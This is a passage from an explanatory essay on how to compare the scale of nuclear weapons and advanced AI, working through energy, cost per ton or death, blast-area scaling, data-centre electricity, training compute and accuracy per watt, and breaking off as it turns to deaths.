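# How to compare the scale of transformative technologies: nuclear weapons and advanced AI

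## What does it mean to say that one technology is bigger than another?

A transformative technology is one that changes an important part of human life in a way that is very hard to undo. Nuclear weapons are a standard example, and many people expect advanced AI to be another. "Advanced AI" here covers both the most capable general AI systems of 2026 and the more capable ones their developers aim to build. Comparing the size of the two technologies requires a scale metric, which is a stated rule for saying how big one technology is compared with another. There is no established literature on scale metrics under that name, so anyone making the comparison has to borrow from weapons research, economic history, strategy, ethics and the evaluation of AI systems.

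Public figures often say that one technology is bigger than another, but they rarely say by what measure. The best-known case is a remark by Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Bloomberg News' *Google CEO thinks AI will be more a profound change than fire* (2020) quotes him as saying at Davos in January 2020 that AI is "more profound than fire or electricity". He had said nearly the same at Davos two years earlier, and when he repeated it on American television in April 2023, Fortune (2023) pointed out that he had been saying it for five years. Pichai might have meant the number of lives changed or the wealth created. On television he added that AI "gets to the essence of what intelligence is", which is not a quantity.

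In May 2023 several hundred scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. It said that reducing this risk should be "a global priority" alongside other risks to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Two risks can both be priorities without being equal in scale, and neither the statement nor the press release gives a measure of priority or scale.

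Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made a prominent comparison in 2026. Scribner (2026), in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, quotes him saying that there has "never been a weapon as powerful" as ill-intentioned people with the latest AI tools. Gates does mention a number of deaths, but his "weapon" is a combination of people and software, so it is unclear whether to compare it with a bomb or with a head of state who has an arsenal.

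### Warheads and models

A chemical explosive releases energy from the bonds between atoms, while a nuclear weapon releases it from the nuclei inside them. In fission, a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons. If enough of the material is close enough together, those neutrons split further nuclei in a chain reaction that lasts about a millionth of a second. In fusion, nuclei of heavy hydrogen join to form helium. This takes enormous heat and pressure, so a thermonuclear weapon (a "hydrogen bomb") uses a fission explosion to set off the fusion.

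Weapons designers express the energy of a nuclear explosion, called its yield, as the mass of TNT that would release the same amount. The Hiroshima bomb of August 1945 yielded about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tonnes of TNT. The largest weapon ever tested, a Soviet device of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons, more than three thousand times as much. Nine states now hold roughly 12,000 warheads, some of which are retired and awaiting dismantlement. Russia and the United States own well over four-fifths of the total.

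An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. The model guesses what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have improved the guess. This repeats across trillions of words. Later, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months, and developers measure its scale by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

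Training an AI model produces a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, at almost no cost, and run as many copies as they have chips for. A developer turns a model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out on a computer or over the internet, and the result goes back to the model as new input. This repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

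In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) find that both technologies depend on finite physical inputs, which helps anyone hoping to control them. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and a model needs advanced chips. But other states can notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists moving across borders, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. Civil nuclear work can also be clearly separated from military work, because a power station can run without bomb-grade material. AI can't be divided this way, since a system that helps chemists make a new drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

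### What is the thing being measured?

"Nuclear weapons" and "AI" can each refer to at least four things, and a comparison may slide from one to another without anyone noticing.

| What is compared | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A device | One warhead | One trained model, or one running copy |
| A stock of devices | The arsenals of nine states | All models, their copies and the chips that run them |
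| A single use | The bombing of Hiroshima | One task that an agent carries out |
| All the consequences | Deterrence, arms races, wars fought or avoided | Changes to work, science, war and government |

Some rows of the comparison match more closely than others. Warheads can be counted, and governments have signed treaties limiting how many they may keep. The number of running copies of an AI model can change by the hour with demand, so a "stock" of AI is closer to a capacity than to a set of objects. Single uses differ even more. The only two uses of nuclear weapons in war were attacks on cities, while a typical use of an AI model is a request for help with an email. AI would therefore look trivial if we compared average uses, though it might not if we compared worst cases.

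Some comparisons match an input for one technology with a finished device from the other. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to UNN's *Humanity must wake up*. On Klyman and Piliero's account of what each technology needs, a closer equivalent to a shipment of chips would be a shipment of enriched uranium, which is still alarming but is a different claim.

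Measures of scale also differ in whether they concern what a technology has done or what it could do. When Pichai first made his comparison in public, in January 2018, AI systems could label photographs and beat people at Go. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) reports him talking about constraints that AI could lift in future, giving clean and cheap energy as an example. So he was comparing AI's expected future with the whole past of fire and electricity. Comparing a possible AI catastrophe with Hiroshima likewise sets something that might happen against something that has. Klyman and Piliero list among the differences between the technologies that AI "has not yet caused mass deaths", and nuclear weapons have clearly been deadlier so far. Gates's billion deaths are hypothetical, so they should be compared with those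 in a possible nuclear war.

### When does "twice as big" make sense?

Once the object and the tense are settled, the claims a person can justifiably make about size depend on the type of scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens drew up the usual classification in 1946, and the types that matter most here are ordinal, interval and ratio scales, along with the logarithmic scale.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a marathon, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. Pichai's "more profound" is an ordinal claim. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports another, Gates's remark in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein that AI is "the most dangerous thing that humans have ever gone near". Neither remark indicates how large the difference is.

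On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, differences are meaningful too. The difference between 10 and 20 degrees equals the difference between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the two temperatures are about 283 and 293, a difference of about 3.5 percent.

To say that one technology is twice as big as another, we need a ratio scale, which is a scale where zero means none of the thing being measured. Weight has such a scale, so a ten-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a five-kilogram one whether we weigh them in kilograms or pounds. Deaths, dollars and energy are also measured on ratio scales.

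A logarithmic scale compresses a ratio scale so that each equal step multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. In earthquake magnitude, one whole step means ten times the ground motion and about 32 times the energy, so a magnitude 8 earthquake releases around a thousand times the energy of a magnitude 6. If *M* = log₁₀(*x*), the difference between two magnitudes determines the ratio of the underlying quantities, *x*₁/*x*₂ = 10^(*M*₁ − *M*₂). Dividing one magnitude by another gives nothing useful. Logarithmic scales suit quantities that range over many powers of ten, such as nuclear yields and training compute, and the statistician Nate Silver applied one to inventions in his Technological Richter Scale.

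The choice of axis can also mislead the eye, because it changes how dramatic the same history looks. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plots economic output and war-making capacity since 2000 BCE on logarithmic axes, and the Industrial Revolution appears as a sharp bend in both lines. The paper adds that similar figures without a logarithmic vertical axis look even more dramatic.

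Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can match people at all kinds of mental work) to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed". The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes the line from a podcast, and Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports a version of it from an essay he published in July 2026. Calling one technology ten times as big as another requires a quantity measured on a ratio scale. Hassabis explained that the faster speed means a decade instead of a century, but he didn't specify what quantity would be ten times as large.

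Suppose we measure average income and, to keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the Industrial Revolution doubled it. There are two fair ways to read "ten times" that gain. If the gains add, income rises by 1,000 percent and people end up eleven times as rich as they began. If the gains multiply, income doubles ten times and people end up 1,024 times as rich. To do this in a decade, income would have to grow by about 27 percent a year on the additive reading and 100 percent a year on the multiplicative one.

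### Energy, harm, capability and structure

The candidate metrics fall into four families. Energetic metrics measure the physical energy a technology releases or uses, in total, per kilogram or per second. The obvious one for a bomb is yield, and the closest equivalent for AI is the electricity a data centre draws, regardless of what its models do with it.

Harm measures count deaths, injuries or destruction that have occurred or could occur. The 2023 statement is about harm in this sense, with extinction as the most extreme case, and so is Gates's figure of a billion deaths.

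Capability measures describe what a technology can do. One measure researchers use to test AI models is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Training compute is often used as a proxy for capability, though it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do.

A structural measure describes how a technology changes what people can decide, undo or avoid. One example is irreversibility. Another is the reach of a decision, meaning how many people it affects, how fast, and how few others can stop it. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon gave a structural reason when he argued in September 2026 that AI threatens humanity more than nuclear weapons do. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Explains Why AI Is Bigger Threat Than Nukes* (2026) quotes him as saying "We know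 how to control nuclear weapons" and "we don't yet know how to control AI". His argument depends on whether people could still stop the technology, not on how many people it would kill.

Breadth is also structural, and it is the dimension economists are most comfortable with. Hindustan Times' *Bill Gates' big AI warning* reproduces a statement in which Donald Trump predicted that AI will be larger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, "possibly as much as 25%" of American GDP. Right or wrong, the forecast has a unit, share of GDP, which most such claims lack. Nuclear weapons barely register by that measure, because nobody sells them on a market and few other industries build on them.

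Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone contrast electricity with nuclear weapons. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, with wide use, much room for improvement and many spillovers. Nuclear weapons are not, though they had an extreme effect on a narrow but important part of life by transforming warfare and international relations. A metric of breadth will therefore rank electricity far above nuclear weapons, a metric of energy per kilogram will reverse the order, and both rankings will be correct.

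### What is the metric for?

If several metrics are all correct, we have to choose between them based on the purpose of the comparison. Four purposes are common, and the best metric differs between them.

Forecasters want a quantity that they can measure regularly and that changes before the outcome occurs. They also need the outcome defined clearly enough that someone can check whether it has happened. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then a grantmaker, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who divide transformative AI into three levels, object that this leaves unclear what would count as comparable. Two forecasters using that definition could agree on a date while predicting different events.

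When deciding where money and attention should go, it is natural to compare risks by expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome times its harm, summed over outcomes. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths and a 10 percent chance of a hundred thousand both amount to ten thousand expected deaths. Expected harm alone does not determine how to divide a budget, because a dollar may reduce one risk much more than another. A person could therefore have signed the 2023 statement while believing that nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe, so long as they also thought that work on AI risk was badly neglected.

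Rules need a measure that inspectors can check in advance, which rules out deaths because they can only be counted after the rule has failed. Yield has worked for nuclear tests. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, a threshold that each could roughly check with seismometers. For AI, Business Standard reports that Hassabis's essay proposes a standards body that would classify models as "Frontier-class" once they pass certain capability thresholds. His rule is therefore based on capability, although his headline comparison with the Industrial Revolution was about impact.

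Comparisons meant to persuade need the least from a metric, and they probably make up most of the comparisons that reach the public. When Klein raised the view that product liability and companies' own interests would keep AI safe, Gates responded by calling AI the most dangerous thing humans have gone near. Then, by Constantin's account, he compared it with drugs, aircraft and cars, all of which have to meet safety rules. These more modest comparisons served him better than the superlative for showing that governments already regulate dangerous products.

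## How much does energy tell us?

Energy is a natural measure to try first. It has a ratio scale, and physicists measure it in joules for both bombs and computers. By convention, a tonne of TNT counts as 4.184 billion joules. Energy is also the measure on which nuclear weapons differed most from everything before them.

### A jump of seven thousand years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) measures that break. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, wanted to know how often progress jumps rather than advancing gradually. For explosives it used the relative effectiveness factor, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of a given explosive.

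The group took its data from an online timeline of explosives and a table on Wikipedia. The series begins with gunpowder around the year 800. Hexanitrobenzene, its most powerful chemical explosive, held the record until the atomic bomb. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. Five years later "Fat Man", the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as effective.

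To turn this leap into years, AI Impacts assumed that progress is exponential, meaning that explosives improve by the same percentage every year. It is easy to reproduce the result roughly. Gunpowder is about half as effective as TNT and hexanitrobenzene about 1.8 times as effective, so the best explosive became 3.6 times better in about 1,140 years. That is one doubling every 620 years. Going from 1.8 to 4,500 takes a little over eleven more doublings:

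log₂(4,500 ÷ 1.8) × 620 years ≈ 11.3 × 620 years ≈ 7,000 years

The group's data omit many improvements between gunpowder and the 1940s. It argues that this matters little, because the known early explosives all score within a narrow range and the endpoints fix the trend. When it fitted a straight line instead, or left gunpowder out, the jump still came to more than 3,000 years. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the jump is very large on any of these trends.

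It matters more which weight the yield is divided by. AI Impacts used the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man, but its figures for chemical explosives leave out the casing. According to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, the opening chapter of a standard American handbook on weapons effects, the complete fission of one pound of uranium or plutonium releases as much energy as 8,000 short tons of TNT, which is 16 million times its own weight. Only about two and a half pounds of material undergo fission in a 20-kiloton bomb, and Fat Man weighed more than 10,000 pounds. The relative effectiveness factor is therefore 4,500 for the whole bomb and 16 million for the material that split. Designers later closed much of this gap, and by 1960, on Grace's figures, the best weapon was 5 million times as effective as TNT.

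The figure of "7,000 years" is also easy to misread, because it combines the size of the leap with the slowness of the trend before it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Against that trend, the same 2,500-fold leap would be worth only six and a half years. Measuring a discontinuity in years shows how surprised a person extrapolating the old trend would have been, but not how large a technology is compared with one from another field.

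The leap from chemical to nuclear explosives was so big because the forces inside a nucleus are far stronger than the bonds between atoms. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, finds that nuclear sources typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. Even the weakest nuclear source holds about a thousand times as much as the best chemical one, with nothing in between, so engineers had no intermediate explosive to build.

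People sometimes credit the chain reaction with the leap in explosive power instead, because a pile of uranium does little until it reaches a critical mass and then reacts very fast. Grace thinks this confuses the rapid reaction inside a single bomb with the historical leap, which came from switching to a different source of energy. Older explosives also worked by chain reactions. She sees no obvious counterpart to that switch in AI. Some writers compare AI to a pile going critical, suggesting that a clever enough AI system could improve itself faster and faster. That may or may not happen, but the record of explosive energy per kilogram isn't evidence for it.

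### Did the bomb make explosions cheaper?

A government might care more about what explosive energy costs than how much the explosive weighs. AI Impacts therefore also looked at cost, and found no leap by that measure. The table gives its estimates in 2014 dollars. The marginal cost is the cost of making one more bomb once the factories existed, and the average cost spreads the cost of the development programme over the bombs built by the end of 1946.

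| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, around 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, around 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bombs, marginal cost | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bombs, average cost | $111,000 |
| 3,000 warheads in an American plan of 2013 | $400 |

On these numbers, the first atomic bombs were a slightly expensive source of explosive energy, or a very expensive one if we include the cost of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that developed them. The price fell a long way afterwards.

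The evidence is weak, as AI Impacts itself says. The marginal cost comes from an anecdote. Just before the Nagasaki mission took off, an admiral asked the pilot if he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million". AI Impacts converted this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divided it by 20 kilotons. For the average cost, it divided about $20 billion by the yield of nine 20-kiloton bombs. The count of nine comes from a question-and-answer website that cites a history of the American arsenal. The same study also gives an estimate of $26 billion for the Manhattan Project, which would raise the average to about $144,000 per ton.

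The TNT price also has problems. It comes from a congressional hearing, cross-checked against a comment on Quora. The study's table dates the price to 1920, but its notes cite a hearing of 1918, and American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years. If 1918 is right, TNT cost nearly $14,000 per ton in 2014 dollars, and most of the difference from the atomic bomb's marginal cost disappears. The price also covers only the explosive, not the casing, fuse or assembly, so it understates the cost of a finished conventional bomb. The $400 figure is even less reliable, because some of the planned warheads may have been refurbished old ones.

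Nuclear weapons therefore probably did not make explosive energy dramatically cheaper in 1945, but the data can't show whether they made it somewhat cheaper or somewhat more expensive.

### Energy per kilogram or energy per dollar?

Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, argues for taking cost seriously. If people start a project as soon as it becomes worth doing, nobody should suddenly find one worth far more than it costs, because somebody would have started it when it was worth only a little more. New technologies could then be suddenly powerful only if they were also very expensive. Grace doesn't think this explains the atomic bomb, although the bomb looks like an example. A few years before it was built, physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so no government had weighed the cost and decided to wait.

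She prefers the explanation that progress is smoother on the things people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. But she doubts that generals cared most about energy per dollar. Destruction per dollar would be closer to what they cared about, and the effect on the chance of winning the war would be closer still. Those measures might show a bigger leap, because aircraft and crews cost far more than the explosives they carried, and an atomic attack needs far fewer of them. A B-29 bomber could carry at most about nine tonnes, so delivering 21,000 tonnes of TNT would have taken more than 2,300 flights, while an atomic attack of the same size needed one aircraft.

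In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tries a measure closer to what the planners wanted, the cost per death. He agrees that the first bombs cost about as much to manufacture as the same energy in TNT. For conventional firebombing, he uses an estimate of £5,000 per death, and he assumes that each atomic bomb would kill about 100,000 people. He estimates that dropping every bomb produced during the war would have been competitive with firebombing, even including the cost of the whole Manhattan Project, and that by 1950, with more than a hundred weapons in the stockpile, atomic bombing was about ten times cheaper. Christiano presents these numbers as rough and invites corrections, but they show how the answer can change when the unit changes from tons of TNT to deaths.

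Christiano makes a strong case for using energy per kilogram as a measure. There are only a few physical ways to store energy, with a wide gap between chemical and nuclear storage, and the conduct of war depends heavily on how much energy fits into a small object. He adds that nuclear power stations, which draw on the same concentrated source, don't seem to have caused a leap comparable to the one in weapons. A power station stays in one place, so its owners gain little from light fuel and care mainly about the price of electricity.

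A commenter on Christiano's post rejects both dollars and tons of TNT as measures, arguing that they make one atomic raid look interchangeable with a long bombing campaign that released more energy in total. The difference between a campaign and a single mission was what mattered to a government deciding whether to surrender. The commenter suggests measuring the time it takes to destroy a target instead, and draws a parallel with AI, where counting a machine's operations per second could hide a similar difference in kind.

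Other commenters doubt that the first bombs changed the strategic position as much as this implies. The United States had fewer than a hundred of them as late as 1948, and it would have had to deliver them in slow bombers that Soviet jet fighters might well have shot down. If so, usable military power did not jump with energy per kilogram in 1945 but some years later, once factories had built a large stockpile and engineers had developed better ways to deliver it. One commenter contrasts this delay with software, which anyone can mass-produce as soon as it exists.

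A more basic objection to the whole exercise is that anyone free to choose the metric and the time window can make a leap appear or vanish. A person who believes that progress is smooth will therefore find a smooth line, and cost per ton of TNT looks like a metric chosen this way. Critics who make this objection would rather look at the physics. Early twentieth-century measurements of atomic masses already showed how much energy the nucleus holds, which no study of gunpowder and TNT could have revealed.

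The objection is right about prediction, but energy per kilogram, the metric behind the factor of a million, is only one way to measure a bomb's size. The choice of metric depends on the purpose. An air force deciding how many bombers to buy needs energy per kilogram, and a treasury comparing two ways of filling bomb casings needs energy per dollar, but neither figure measures nuclear weapons as a whole.

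### What does a megaton destroy?

Even the energy of a single explosion is a poor guide to how much it destroys. Take the distance at which a blast is still strong enough to knock down a house. The energy spreads out through a volume of air, and volume grows with the cube of distance. An explosion with eight times the energy can bring eight times the volume to the same pressure, but a sphere with eight times the volume is only twice as wide. *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the handbook by Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan, expresses this as a scaling law:

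*d* = *d*₁ × *W*^(1/3)

Here *W* is the yield in kilotons, *d*₁ is the distance at which a one-kiloton explosion produces a certain pressure, and *d* is the distance at which the larger explosion produces the same pressure. Cities are spread over the ground, so the damage depends on the area of a circle, which grows with the square of *d*. Squaring *W*^(1/3) gives *W*^(2/3). Analysts use this to define equivalent megatonnage:

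EMT = *Y*^(2/3), with the yield *Y* in megatons

According to Atomic Archive's *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, one 1-megaton bomb would destroy 80 square miles, while eight 125-kiloton bombs, with the same total energy, would destroy 160. This is one reason the nuclear powers developed missiles that carry several smaller warheads instead of one large one.

The same formula shrinks the largest bomb in history. The Soviet test of 1961 yielded about 50 megatons and Fat Man about 21 kilotons, or 0.021 megatons:

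Ratio of yields: 50 ÷ 0.021 ≈ 2,400

Ratio of equivalent megatonnage: 50^(2/3) ÷ 0.021^(2/3) ≈ 13.6 ÷ 0.076 ≈ 180

The Soviet bomb released about 2,400 times as much energy but would have flattened only about 180 times the area. Some analysts use the square root of the yield for weapons above one megaton, because few targets are large enough to fill the area such a weapon can destroy. With that adjustment, the ratio drops from about 180 to about 93.

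Converting equivalent megatonnage into an area requires a definition of "destroyed". Our World in Data's *Estimated destroyable area by nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* assumes 20 square miles per equivalent megaton, a quarter of Atomic Archive's figure. The 50-megaton bomb would therefore destroy about 270 square miles by the first figure, or about 1,090 by the second. The choice of figure doesn't affect the ratio between the areas two bombs would destroy, because it changes both areas by the same factor.

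The formula also covers only blast. According to *General Principles of Nuclear Explosions*, about half the energy of a fission weapon detonated in the air goes into the blast wave and about 35 percent into heat and light, so a 20-kiloton bomb produces roughly the blast of 10 kilotons of TNT. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, whereas blast fills the inside, so in perfectly clear air the area exposed to a given dose of heat would grow in direct proportion to the yield. Real air absorbs some of the heat, but large weapons still do more damage by fire than by blast, and equivalent megatonnage understates their effect. The stated yield also leaves out the delayed radiation from fallout, and neither measure includes the climate cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

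Energy doesn't fully determine destruction, even when we compare one nuclear weapon with another. Analysts also need to know how the energy spreads and what the target cities are like.

### Counting data centres in kilotons

AI systems run on electricity, so the comparison in joules is easy to make. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that Colossus 2, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts. It ranks second in the November 2026 update, behind a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic and that can draw about 1,037 megawatts. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so we can work out how long Colossus 2 takes to use the energy that Fat Man released:

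21 kilotons × 4.184 × 10¹² joules per kiloton ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³ joules

8.8 × 10¹³ joules ÷ 9.46 × 10⁸ joules per second ≈ 93,000 seconds ≈ 26 hours

This figure is arithmetic, not a finding by Epoch AI. It assumes the computers run at full capacity all the time, and it excludes the power used for cooling. Epoch AI expects most of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would put the answer between 18 and 36 hours.

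The same calculation works for the whole industry. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the electricity use of all data centres in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours. At 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules per terawatt-hour, this equals about 417 megatons of TNT, or nearly 20,000 Nagasaki bombs. Again, this is only arithmetic, and the total includes data centres that stream films and store photographs. The share that goes to AI is growing quickly. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50 percent in 2025, against 17 percent for data centres overall. The agency expects all data centres together to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 817 megatons.

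Similar amounts of energy can have very different effects. By the usual United Nations estimate, all atmospheric nuclear tests together released about 440 megatons of energy, close to what the world's data centres used in 2025. The tests spread radioactive fallout across the planet, while the data centres turned almost all of their energy into warm air. San Diego, which Epoch AI uses for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts on average, so about every 30 hours it uses as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb released.

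The difference is partly due to how quickly the energy was released. Fat Man's chain reaction lasted about a millionth of a second, so its average power during that time was roughly 90 billion times that of Colossus 2. The bomb's energy was also more concentrated. It came from a few kilograms of plutonium over a city, while a data centre spreads its energy over many halls of equipment and removes the heat as it is produced.

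The purpose of the energy matters most for the comparison with AI. A bomb uses its energy to destroy things, so energy measures its effect, though imperfectly. Halving the yield reduces the area destroyed by the blast to about 63 percent of the original. A data centre uses energy to process information, and the result depends on the information. The same amount of energy could produce a thousand party invitations or the design of a new drug. If engineers replace the chips with ones that need half the electricity, the data centre does the same work with half the energy, so for AI, energy measures only an input.

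### Power per kilogram

If rate and concentration explain why equal amounts of energy have such different effects, a better measure might include both. One such measure is power density, the energy released per second per kilogram. Fat Man averaged about 2 × 10¹⁶ watts per kilogram during its chain reaction. A typical AI server with eight Nvidia H100 chips weighs about 130 kilograms and draws about 10 kilowatts, or nearly 80 watts per kilogram.

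Power density reflects the violence of a nuclear explosion but not the total energy released. In 2012 the lasers of the National Ignition Facility in California delivered a peak of 500 trillion watts, about 25 times the average power use of all humanity, to a target two millimetres wide. Because the pulse was so short, it carried less energy than half a kilogram of TNT and posed no danger to nearby towns, despite its extraordinary power density.

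The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson calls the same quantity energy rate density and proposes it as a measure of complexity for systems that sustain themselves on a steady flow of energy. Converted to watts per kilogram, his estimates are about 0.0002 for the Sun, 2 for an animal's body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for modern society. This order fits the common intuition that a brain is more complex than a star, and it seems that AI could be placed on the same scale.

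The AI server would then score about five times higher than the brain. But a hairdryer, at roughly 4,000 watts per kilogram, would score higher than both. Chaisson's defenders can reasonably reply that his theory compares broad classes of systems across cosmic history, not household appliances, but that limit also makes it unsuitable for comparing nuclear weapons with AI. Engineers who made a server more efficient would lower its score, even if it did the same work. The measure doesn't apply to a bomb, because a bomb doesn't maintain a steady flow of energy.

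### Ranking whole civilisations

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed sorting civilisations by the power they command. Type I used about as much as humanity did at the time, Type II used the whole output of its star, and Type III used that of its galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned this into a continuous scale and moved Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10, with the power *P* in watts

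Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, which gives *K* ≈ 0.73. The scale is logarithmic, so doubling our energy use would add only 0.03. The world's data centres average about 55 billion watts, and switching them all off would lower *K* by about 0.0001. Nuclear weapons add nothing while they sit in storage, yet Fat Man would have rated about 1.4, well above a Type I civilisation, for the millionth of a second in which it exploded. Sustained power was a sensible measure for Kardashev, who wanted to know what kinds of radio signal astronomers might detect from other civilisations, but it's a bad way to find the technologies that matter most on one planet.

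Sagan recognised that energy alone was an incomplete measure, so he added a letter for the amount of distinct information a civilisation holds, starting with A for a million bits and multiplying by ten with each letter. He placed the humanity of the early 1970s at 0.7H, where H stands for 10¹³ bits. This is the first measure here that could count the information that makes up an AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, fills a file of 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, which would give that one file the same letter as Sagan's estimate for all of humanity.

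That result is absurd, partly because a file's size doesn't measure how much distinct information it contains. Many of a model's weights are redundant, and much of what they encode came from books and websites that Sagan would already have counted. Even a perfect count would miss most of what matters about AI. Running a thousand copies of a model adds no new information, though the copies may do a thousand times as much work. A short recipe for a nerve agent contains fewer bits than a long novel but could do far more harm.

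### Counting operations

Training compute comes closer to the way AI developers think about size. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation of the number of operations is:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. A token is a short piece of text, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a guess and about four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

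Converting this back into energy shows why compute is the better measure. Suppose each H100 chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. With 100,000 chips, the training takes about five weeks and uses as much energy as about 100 kilotons of TNT. A later chip that performs twice as many operations per joule would cut this to about 50 kilotons, even though the training compute and the finished model would be the same.

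Compute also has a clear unit and grows fast enough to be worth tracking. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* measures data centres by how many H100 chips it would take to match their peak performance. By this measure, the leading sites had the equivalent of about 100,000 chips in mid-2024, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million. It also projected that the largest training runs would use about 2.5 million within two years if they kept growing at the same pace. Because developers can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, legislators have written compute thresholds into law.

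But compute measures the effort that goes into training, and because training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model in 2026 than it did in 2023. Compute leaves out the work a model does after training, which depends partly on whether developers run one copy or a million. It also can't be used to compare AI with nuclear weapons, because a warhead performs almost no arithmetic. Concluding from this that warheads are a minor technology would be the reverse of the mistake that Christiano's commenter warned about.

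### Intelligence per watt

Researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI have tried to account for the results of computation with "intelligence per watt", a model's accuracy on a set of questions divided by the power it draws. Clark, in *Import AI 435*, a newsletter on AI research, calls it "the miles per gallon metric for machine intelligence". The researchers put about a million queries to openly available models, including some small enough to run locally on a laptop, and to leading commercial ones. They found that accuracy per watt had risen 5.3 times in two years because of better models and chips. The local models could accurately answer 88.7 percent of the queries.

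Accuracy per watt is useful for deciding whether a laptop can replace a remote data centre. It is a poor measure of scale because it measures efficiency, like miles per gallon, and a moped gets more miles per gallon than a freight train. A model that gets 60 percent of answers right on 10 watts scores almost seven times as high as one that gets 90 percent right on 100 watts, although the second might solve problems that the first never could. Watts also measure energy per second, so a model that takes ten times as long over each answer at the same power gets the same score unless the researchers count joules instead.

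The test covered only single questions with single answers. Clark compares these to simple search engine queries, as opposed to the long exchanges that more demanding users have with a model. The large commercial models kept their lead on tasks that need extended reasoning. A harder set of questions could therefore change the ranking without changing any machine's power draw. Choosing those questions is a problem of measuring intelligence rather than energy.

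## Is the number of people a technology could kill a better measure?

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually have deaths in mind rather than joules. A death counts the same whether a bomb or a computer program causes it. But neither technology has caused an especially large number of deaths so far. The two atomic bombs of August 1945 had killed roughly 200,000 people by the end of that year, while road accidents kill about 1.2 million every year. Anyone who thinks nuclear weapons are bigger than cars must be counting the people the weapons could kill, which requires a way of estimating deaths that haven't happened.

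### A number for every weapon

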